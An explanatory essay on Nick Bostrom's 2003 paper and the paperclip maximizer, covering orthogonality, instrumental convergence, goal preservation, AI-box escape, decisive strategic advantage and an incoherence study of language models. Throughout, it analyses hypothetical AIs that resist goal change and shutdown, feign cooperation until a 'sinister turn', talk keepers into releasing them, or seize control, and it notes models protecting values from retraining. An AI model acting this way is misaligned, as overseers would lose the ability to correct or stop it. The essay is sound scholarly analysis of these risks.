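# Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" and the paperclip maximizer

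## What the 2003 paper says, and its two mentions of paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is a six-page paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers how machines far more intelligent than any human would differ from earlier inventions, what goals their makers should give them, and whether people should hurry or delay their arrival. Most readers now know it for a two-sentence example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Writers on AI risk call this AI the paperclip maximizer, a name that does not appear in the paper.

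By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a book chapter on Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute. He founded the institute at Oxford in 2005. The paper appeared in the second volume of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*, conference proceedings edited by I. Smit and others (pp. 12-17). It was reprinted in 2006 and then in Susan Schneider's 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. The version on Bostrom's website, which is the one most people read, is marked as slightly revised.

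Bostrom writes that space allows only a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". This caveat matters because much later argument relies on single sentences from the paper. On his website, he now describes the paper as a case for solving the AI alignment problem (how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) before anyone creates superintelligence.

### What counts as a superintelligence

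For Bostrom, an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields he names social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He had given nearly the same definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), with "much smarter than" instead of "vastly outperforms". Neither definition specifies what a superintelligence is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The 1998 paper adds that it might or might not be conscious.

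Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is demanding enough to exclude Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess and even there was not vastly better than the best humans. The definition also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but they are too loosely organized to count as intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Excluding them matters because the rest of the paper is about a single agent with a goal of its own, which a scientific community does not have.

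Later definitions of superintelligence are also broad. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines it as an intellect that does far better than humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", and no longer makes the comparison with the best human brains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly reserves the term for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, rather than excellence in a few.

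All of these definitions describe performance and leave out what the intellect is trying to achieve. Both paperclip passages depend on that omission. The phrase "general wisdom" is a little awkward, since many people would refuse to call a mind wise if it cared only about paperclips. Bostrom presumably meant good judgement about means. He used "intelligence" in that sense in 2014, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes him as meaning something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

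### Eight differences from other technologies

The second section of the paper argues that superintelligence would not be one more tool that adds a bit to human abilities. Bostrom gives eight reasons:

1. It may be the last invention people ever need to make, because it would do research better than any human and possibly better than all humans together.
2. It would speed up every other technology. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to develop quickly whatever people could already foresee, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power, an end to ageing, fine control of human moods and motives, and uploading (running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer).
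3. It would lead to still more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and through changes to its own source code.
4. Artificial minds are easy to copy. After the first one, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware.
5. It may arrive suddenly, with the last step up from human-level AI taking perhaps days.
6. It could make its own plans and act on its own initiative, so "autonomous agent" may describe it better than "tool".
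7. Its motives need not resemble human ones.
8. Its psychology may not either. It might avoid some human errors and make others that "not even the most hapless human would make", and its inner life, if it has one, could be quite unlike ours.

The first five items are forecasts about effects and speed. The last three are about what kind of mind this could be, and their claims are much weaker, only that something is possible or that an assumption is unsafe. Throughout, Bostrom argues against anthropomorphism, the habit of picturing the machine as a clever person. The first paperclip passage is part of the seventh item.

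In Section 3, Bostrom says that, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence would be better at it than people are, so people could let it answer some hard moral questions, including what they really meant by a request. He warns in Section 4 that the choice of its top goal is still just as important. He recommends friendliness, by which he means benevolence towards all humans and probably many other sentient creatures, and argues that a machine that starts out friendly would not choose to stop being friendly. In Section 5, he weighs the benefits of superintelligence against its risks and concludes that the safest course seems to be to build it as soon as possible, though "with great care".

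### The two passages

The first passage gives an example of a possible mind. Bostrom observes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have the goal of serving humanity, or one particular human, with no wish to rebel. He adds that it seems "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Such a machine "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

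This passage pairs the paperclip machine with a perfectly willing servant to show how far artificial motives could differ from human ones in either direction. Bostrom introduces this conclusion with the words "For better or worse." In the passage, no programmer makes a mistake and Earth is not harmed.

Bostrom describes the catastrophe in section 5, where he lists ways people could fail to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Returning to "the earlier example", he says such a mistake could produce a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips. It would then start converting the whole of Earth, and after that "increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories. In many retellings, it turns the planet into paperclips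 rather than factories.

### From the goal to the catastrophe

Bostrom goes from the goal to the loss of the planet in one clause. Spelled out, the inference runs roughly like this:

1. The AI judges every option by its consequences for its top goal.
2. That goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, so more is always better, however many there already are.
3. Matter and energy can go into making paperclips, and whatever the AI leaves alone adds nothing to the count.
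4. Nothing but paperclips has any value to the AI. Forests, cities and people matter only if they raise or lower the number.
5. So, for any matter within reach, the AI ranks using it above leaving it, unless the effort would cost more paperclips than it yields.
6. The AI has the power to carry out the plan it ranks highest, whatever anyone else does.
7. It therefore converts Earth, which is nearest, and then moves outwards.

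The clause about Earth and space leaves three of these premises unstated: that the goal has no upper limit, that nothing else has value to the AI, and that the AI has the power to act. The first two come from the phrases "as many as possible" and "sole goal", which occur only in the first passage. The second passage refers only to a top goal of manufacturing paperclips, which one small factory might satisfy. The third premise comes from section 4, where Bostrom says that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. The same qualification should apply to the paperclip case, but the sentence in section 5 omits it.

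The paper contains no arithmetic, but a rough calculation (not Bostrom's) shows how its premises work together. A paperclip weighs about a gram and Earth about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the planet would make at most about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips, if every atom could become part of a clip and none were needed for machinery. Sparing 1% of the planet for people to live on would mean about 6 × 10²⁵ fewer paperclips. The AI's goal gives no value to anything gained in return, so the AI would not spare that 1%, even if it had no hatred of people.

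The argument doesn't need the premise that people have no value to the AI, because a little concern for them would also be outweighed. If all eight billion people would die without that 1%, sparing it would be worthwhile to the AI only if it valued each person at more than about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ paperclips.

Setting an upper limit on the number of paperclips seems a more promising way to avoid the problem. A trillion paperclips would take a million tonnes of material, a negligible part of the planet. In the 2014 interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked Bostrom why we couldn't request a limited number, such as 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that the AI would then maximize the probability of having made exactly that number. It would still have a reason to get rid of people who might shut it off, and after making the thousand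 paperclips it could keep recounting them with equipment the size of a planet or larger.

This reply assumes that the AI seeks unlimited certainty instead of unlimited paperclips, so it works against an AI that maximizes something. But the designers could tell the machine to stop once it was, say, 95% sure. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the 2014 book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports Bostrom's answer that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way humans would find natural. That is true, but it means only that a disaster is not ruled out, whereas the original argument was that one follows. Danaher says he does not know what to make of it all. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, points out that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should also make vast infrastructure less worthwhile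 to an AI.

The word "paperclip" is also ambiguous. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. If tiny clips count, the figure of 6 × 10²⁷ is far too low. If a paperclip must have some real chance of holding paper together, the AI needs to leave some paper and somebody to use it, which makes it considerably less threatening. The 2003 paper does not discuss this, and the example works only if clips still count when nobody is left to use them.

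### What the paper leaves out

Several familiar parts of the story are missing from the 2003 text, including the factory owner or anyone else who asks for paperclips. Ough quotes the sentence about Earth and space, but introduces it with an AI whose task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory. Petersen imagines an enterprising paperclip company. Bostrom himself later told Vice that "maybe we built it to run our paper-clip factory". The 2003 paper mentions only a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake. It does not specify whether the team asked for paperclips and forgot to say how many, or wanted something else entirely. The two errors would call for different precautions.

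The 2003 passages also do not mention human bodies or an off switch, and readers have to infer what happens to the inhabitants of a planet that becomes a factory. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview published by Oxford University Press, Bostrom says that the AI might use the atoms in human bodies, and might eliminate people first so that they could not switch it off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) ends its version with humans turned into paperclips, as King Midas's loved ones were turned into gold.

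The third omission, and the one that matters most to the argument, is a general account of why an AI would seek resources. Bostrom hardly needs one for paperclips, since making more of them takes more matter, but that reasoning doesn't extend to goals with no physical product. By 2014 he had a broader claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. One example the IEET article takes from the book is an AI that is given the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

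### The false utopia

Right after the passage about paperclip factories, Bostrom describes what he calls a more subtle failure. A superintelligence might bring about a state of affairs "that we might now judge as desirable" but which is really a false utopia, in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost".

He gives no example, but his list of coming technologies suggests a world in which fine control of mood and motivation keeps everybody content and nobody notices what has been lost. The IEET article quotes another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, from whom Bostrom took the term "friendliness". Yudkowsky imagines aliens who share almost all human values but get bored much less easily, and who might use most of their computing power to replay one best experience with tiny variations.

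Anyone shown a plan to cover Earth with paperclip factories would reject it, so in principle an honest description of the outcome in advance would expose the mistake. But people shown the false utopia might approve it. The flaw would then be in their own idea of a good future, and careful programming would only carry out that idea more faithfully. In the interview with Miles, Bostrom applied this point to history, saying that if an earlier age had been able to make its values permanent, it would have made its moral blind spots permanent too.

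Section 3 of the paper contains a possible remedy. People could ask the superintelligence how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. The answer might well expose a false utopia. But the remedy helps only if the machine's top goal already gives it a reason to answer honestly and to act on the answer, and a paperclip maximizer would have no such reason.

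## Whether a superintelligence could have any goal, and whether it would keep it

Bostrom's 2003 paper makes three claims about a superintelligence's goals: they need not resemble human goals, its top goal should be friendliness, and it would not choose to give up its top goal. Bostrom spends one paragraph on the first claim and gives almost no argument for it. He argued for it later in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), where he asked readers to picture the space of all possible minds.

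### Any goal with any intelligence

Human minds would form a small cluster in that space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem very different people. An AI could differ from both of them more than a space alien would. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

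The general claim, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and that skill can serve any goal. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

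Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent AI might not discover what is morally right or be moved to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire already in place. If he was right, an AI could know what is moral and have no motive to act on it. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have stronger desires that override them, or it might never form those beliefs despite being extremely intelligent.

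Bostrom treats irrational goals in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

Petersen doubts this, using a version of the case from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her goals in effect change twice a week, which makes her a bad planner by Bostrom's own standards. So the content of a goal can interfere with instrumental rationality. But this doesn't help much against the paperclip maximizer, because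 its goal stays the same from day to day.

The orthogonality thesis is therefore fairly hard to dispute, partly because Bostrom defines intelligence without anything that might constrain goals. But it covers only what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't mean giving an AI a chosen goal would be easy. He does add that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. This engineering claim looks less certain now than in 2012. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and it isn't obvious that this method would more easily produce an AI that cares only about pi than one with human values.

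### Different goals, similar means

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued that some of an AI's behaviour is predictable even if it could want almost anything. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, held that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and guard their goals against modification. He presented this as an answer to people who assume that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. Nobody has to program these tendencies in because, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective.

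Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without feeling any urge to, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He called the idea instrumental convergence and listed five instrumental goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

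The argument about resources adds a reason for expansion that the 2003 paper lacked, one that applies even if the goal isn't to make a physical product. Suppose a superintelligence cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences for the planet and computers that work out how to run it better. Once it can build self-reproducing probes, one successful launch would give it access to a large part of the observable universe, so even a small benefit would be reason enough to send one. Bostrom says this holds only if the technology takes few resources and the AI has no rivals of similar power, who would complicate the calculation in ways that he says nobody fully understands.

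Several philosophers have since argued that instrumental convergence supports less than Bostrom wanted. The thesis is that certain means raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that a means to one of them may not serve the whole set. An AI that wants to make paperclips and also wants to obey any order to shut down has a reason to survive and a reason not to resist being switched off, and the thesis alone doesn't settle which is stronger.

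*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an AI would want options or resources so strongly that it would permanently harm humanity to get them. Formal work by Turner and colleagues and by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggests that rational agents tend to keep their options open, but people do this too, and it rarely leads them to disempower everyone else. It is easy to argue that an AI would cause such harm if its goal had no upper limit, such as "as many paperclips as possible", but for most other goals that argument still has to be made.

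Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Philosophers have offered accounts based on probability and on a looser notion of fit. Sharadin argues that on either account, instrumental convergence gives people no reason to be scared. This objection seems weaker against the paperclip case than against the general thesis, because a paperclip maximizer can compare the expected number of paperclips under each plan.

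### Whether a superintelligence would become ethical by itself

Petersen accepts most of Bostrom's premises and tries to draw a more hopeful conclusion from them. Programmers cannot write out a complicated goal in full, so the AI would have to learn the details. But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the AI corrects its goal against some further standard, that standard was already its final goal, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary.

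Petersen's answer is that the AI would seek coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, much as people do when they work out over the years what they really want. It would also want its goals to fit those of its future selves, since they have to carry out its plans. Software is so easy to copy that there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen applies the same reasoning backwards to the AI's designers, who are its predecessors. The AI should interpret its goal in the light of theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that could hold paper. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's. Petersen thinks an AI that tries to make all these goals cohere is more or less doing ethics.

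The backwards step in Petersen's argument is the weak one. An AI has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because their actions will affect the number of paperclips. Once its designers can no longer interfere, their wishes don't affect that number. A woman whose parents had children so that somebody would take over the farm can know this and still move to the city without being incoherent. Petersen has a better case when the AI's goal is still unsettled, because the designers' intentions are then an obvious source of guidance. But the AI would consult them only if it were already trying to find out what its designers meant.

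Petersen also concedes that the argument fails for goals simple enough to need no learning. Perhaps someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, and then "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, so if they were independent, 30% overall would require about 82% confidence in each, which seems high for the backwards step.

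### Friendliness, and towards whom

If good motives do not come with intelligence, the designers have to supply them. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends making friendliness the top goal, but he leaves open how exactly to define it or build it in. He wants at least every human to get a substantial share of the benefits. If those benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so making sure everyone gets a share matters more than how the benefits are divided.

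This works well for things that can be divided, like wealth or medical care. It helps less when people want incompatible things for the whole world. If some want to leave the other planets untouched and others want to settle them, abundance cannot satisfy both. Bostrom says only that such questions need further thought.

Bostrom also worries about an AI that serves only its creators. Such an AI would do exactly what its makers intended, and better technical work on goals would only make it serve them more reliably. Making an AI friendly therefore depends partly on the people in charge of the project choosing that goal, and the paper doesn't propose a way to get them to choose it.

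### Asking the machine what people meant

In Section 3 of the paper, Bostrom suggests that designers may not need to define human flourishing precisely enough to program it, which nobody can yet do. They could give the superintelligence a rough goal and have it work out what they really intended.

The proposal depends on both the AI's knowledge of what people meant and its motive to act on that knowledge. Superintelligence more or less guarantees the knowledge, but not the motive. In one of Bostrom's later examples, which Petersen repeats, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. This AI need not have misunderstood anybody. It could explain, more clearly than its designers, that they wanted people to be happy. But its goal is smiles, and knowing that its designers wanted something else does not by itself give it a motive to pursue that instead.

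Asking an AI questions wouldn't reliably reveal that it has the wrong goal. Bostrom observed in 2012 that such an AI may cooperate while cooperation serves its goal, and that its behaviour would take a "sinister turn" once circumstances changed. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles, for example, has good reason to give sensible advice about happiness while people can still switch it off.

So the designers must first build an AI whose goal is to do what they meant, and only then can they leave the details to it. This makes their task smaller, because they have to specify a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Such an AI would treat their clumsy wording as evidence of what they meant, not as an instruction to follow to the letter. But the smaller task is still hard. Bostrom later proposed an AI that weighs many possible goals by how likely each is to be the right one,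 according to a criterion its designers supply. Petersen objects that this mostly replaces the problem of specifying the goal with the problem of writing the criterion, which nobody knows how to do.

Even if an AI has the right motive and asks how people with better minds would judge an outcome, different ways of improving their minds might lead to different judgements, and somebody has to choose between them. And if some moral disagreements have no correct answer, a superintelligence has no advantage in settling them.

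### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose the designers succeed and the AI starts out friendly. It might still change later, particularly if it can rewrite its own code. Bostrom argues that it would not do so on purpose. A friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not really your friend. The argument behind the comparison has these steps:

1. The agent has a top goal, X, and ranks its options by how well it expects each to achieve X.
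2. One of its options is to replace X with a different goal, Y.
3. After the replacement, it would work for Y.
4. An agent that works for Y will probably achieve less of X than one that works for X.
5. So the agent ranks the replacement below keeping X, unless the replacement brings some other gain in X.
6. A rational agent does not choose an option when it ranks another one higher.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a factory that can make a million items a year for ten years. Its makers have lost interest in paperclips and ask it to change its goal to making staples. It expects to make ten million paperclips if it refuses, and ten million staples and no paperclips if it agrees. After the change it would value the staples, but it has to decide before the change, while its goal still gives them no value, so it refuses.

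Now suppose the makers offer to have another factory produce twelve million paperclips if it agrees to a change of goal. By the same reasoning, it should accept. So the argument doesn't show that an agent would always keep its goal, and Bostrom says only that changing it will "generally" be irrational.

*The Superintelligent Will* lists four kinds of exception. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because other agents care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its goals if storing that part would take more resources than its likely importance justifies. The exceptions about bargains and other agents' wishes would matter little to a superintelligence with no rivals. A final goal about its own goals is more promising, since designers could try to give an AI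 one. An AI whose final goal was to have whatever goals people would endorse on reflection would have a reason to accept correction.

Without something like that, goal preservation protects every top goal equally, whether the goal is friendliness, making paperclips, or something nearly right. If the designers define friendliness as contentment and forget about freedom, the AI would resist any correction because, by its own standard, the correction would mean less contentment. Bostrom sees goal preservation as a reason to build AIs with an explicit top goal, but it is a good reason only if the designers get that goal right the first time.

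Bostrom exempts humans from the argument because people have many competing drives that vary with their state, and may have no top goal. His 2012 example is someone who doesn't care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. The argument applies to an AI only if the AI has what he calls a "definite, declarative goal-structure". He also claims only that a friendly AI would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness, which does not rule out accidental change.

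### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and stops on the second day, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

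A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall painted and knows it won't be unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They say an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes, because it never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she still has that goal when the failure comes.

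The critic seems right about the kind of agent Bostrom describes. His 2003 paper specifies that the agent judges its options by the goals it holds when it chooses. In the notation of one participant in the thread, such an agent maximizes the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the agent's present values. Another agent might maximize the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ), scoring each future state by the values it will have at that time. Offered the change to staples, the first agent compares ten million with zero and refuses, while the second compares ten million with ten million and is indifferent. If it can, the second agent will switch to a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy, so it would be poor at the work it was given.

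Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also supports Bostrom on this point. Using decision theory, he finds a bias towards preserving one's desires even when those desires are chosen at random.

Southan says in the thread that the paper isn't about particular scoring rules and doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. The remaining disagreement, about what rationality forbids, is fairly narrow and matters less for safety than which kind of agent developers will build.

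### Language models have no written-in top goal

In 2003, it was natural to imagine that programmers would write an AI's goal into its code. A language model instead gets any goals it has from training, in which developers teach it to predict text and then reward it for useful behaviour. It therefore lacks the explicit goal structure that Bostrom's argument requires. It might still behave as if it had a stable goal, and in some experiments models have acted to protect their existing values from further training.

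In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models behave when they go wrong. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias and variance. The error is all bias if the model picks the same wrong answer every time, but much of it is variance if the answers scatter. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 to 1. A superintelligence that steadily made paperclips when its makers wanted it to be friendly would score close to 0.

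The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

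Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim at faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

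Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against expecting a paperclip maximizer to emerge just because models get bigger. But they measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the model becomes more dependable. For example, if a model's total error fell from 40 to 10 while variance's share grew from 50% to 80%, it would count as more incoherent, even though its random error had fallen from 20 to 8 and its consistent error from 20 to 2.

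Incoherence can also be reduced. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. It could still check a plan several times before acting, and developers have commercial reasons to train models that stay coherent through long tasks.

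The tests also had little chance of finding a paperclip maximizer. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in a way that mattered for these tasks. Rewarding the wrong thing is the kind of mistake Bostrom's well-meaning programmers make. Hägele and colleagues worry that when training does this, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink and it would not.

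## The power of the first superintelligence and the case for building it soon

Bostrom thinks that quite possibly neither people nor other AIs could limit the harm by stopping a superintelligence that had a wrong goal. In 2003, getting from existing machines to human-level AI looked much harder to him than getting from there to superintelligence, so he thought the last step might take days. The first AI to take that step would have no equals for a time. It would plan better than anyone and could use the time to develop decisive weapons. It could then bring about almost any outcome, so the future would depend on its top goal.

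Bostrom expects that such an AI could kill its opponents, persuade them or block what they try to do. He also doubts that locking it up would work, because an AI on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by typed text, might persuade its keepers to release it. His evidence is Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the AI in a typed conversation and a volunteer played the keeper. By 2002 he had run the experiment twice, and both volunteers let him out. Bostrom is right to call this evidence preliminary, since there were only two volunteers and Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations.

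Bostrom later named two parts of this argument. His 2014 book defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a technological lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Benthall 2015, *Don't Fear the Reaper*). A "singleton" is a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions and that nobody can overrule. A world government would count as one, as would an AI that used a decisive strategic advantage to remove all competition.

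The advantage in this argument belongs to the AI. The laboratory or country that built the AI shares in the advantage only if it gave the AI the goal it intended. An unrivalled paperclip maximizer would be as bad for the winners of a race as for the losers, so the argument gives a reason to race only to those already confident about the goal. By 2014 Bostrom was warning that a race would reduce spending on safety, according to a 2020 blog summary of chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*.

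### How much a head start is worth

According to the same blog's summary of the fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom argues that a lead of months might be enough. That depends on how fast the leader is improving. As an illustration, suppose the runner-up is three months behind. If both AIs' capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the factor is 8, and if it doubles every week, the factor is more than 8,000.

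Experts have mostly expected the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence to take longer than a few days. In a 2014 survey described in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. On those estimates, a rival three months behind would usually have plenty of time to catch up.

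The economist Robin Hanson, whose earlier discussion of the singularity Bostrom cites in the 2003 paper, debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the world. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, so one insight is unlikely to give a small team such a lead. He also argued that competitors copy and buy improvements from each other, which a project working alone would miss. Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ only modestly in design from chimpanzee brains but give humans vastly more power, and that an AI redesigning itself would have a feedback loop that no company or species has had.

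Benthall questions the feedback loop, using a formula from the 2014 book:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. If the AI works on itself, O grows with I, and if R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But R may grow too, because the easy discoveries come first. If O and R both rise in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate instead of exploding.

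Benthall then applies this to prediction, which most other skills depend on. A reasoner can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy cannot improve beyond perfect, and hardware limits speed. An AI has no intelligent way to choose the assumptions it holds before seeing any evidence, and data has to come from the outside world. So an AI cannot improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its code.

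This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could become all-powerful just by thinking, without outside resources. It is less convincing as a reason to expect superintelligence to arrive slowly, because growth at a constant speed can still be fast. An AI that gained the equivalent of one human's intelligence every week would never "explode", but within a few months it would be far more intelligent than any human. The ceilings on accuracy and speed matter only if human performance is already near them, which Benthall doesn't show. An AI that can earn money can also buy hardware and data. Benthall accepts that the argument isn't decisive.

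### Leads between developers

No developer now has a public lead that looks decisive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A developer's internal lead could be larger than its public models suggest.

The feedback loop has started, because developers use their own models to write code and help with research. If this doubled the pace of progress, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before. That pace would still be far too slow for a transition in days, and rivals with similar models can speed up their research too. Hanson's picture of many developers close together therefore fits the present better than Bostrom's, but that could change quickly if one developer's research accelerated much more than the others'.

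Rivals might also intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance of AI. If this deterrence works, the first superintelligence may never have a period without equals. But states have to notice a rival's project in time to sabotage it. They would have many chances if the transition to superintelligence took years, but if it took days, it might be over before they agreed on what was happening.

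### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom ends the 2003 paper with advice on when to build superintelligence. He thinks that if it is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take the risk of building it at some point. But a superintelligence could help with other existential risks, which *Existential Risks* (2002) defines as threats that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His main example is molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, which people might use for war or terrorism.

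Bostrom argues that if superintelligence comes before nanotechnology, people may have to survive only one of the two dangers, because a superintelligence could protect them from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not protect them from a superintelligence, so they would have to survive both dangers if it came first. He concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seems to minimize the overall risk.

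Bostrom gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20% chance. (The experts in the 2014 survey put the risk from superintelligence at 18% on average.) If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%, provided the AI then eliminates the danger from nanotechnology.

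But if nanotechnology comes first, researchers can use the extra time before superintelligence to make it safer. Suppose the delay lowers the AI risk from 20% to r. With a 10% risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9r, which is below 20% if r is below about 11%. So if the delay roughly halves the AI risk, developing nanotechnology first is safer, which reverses Bostrom's order.

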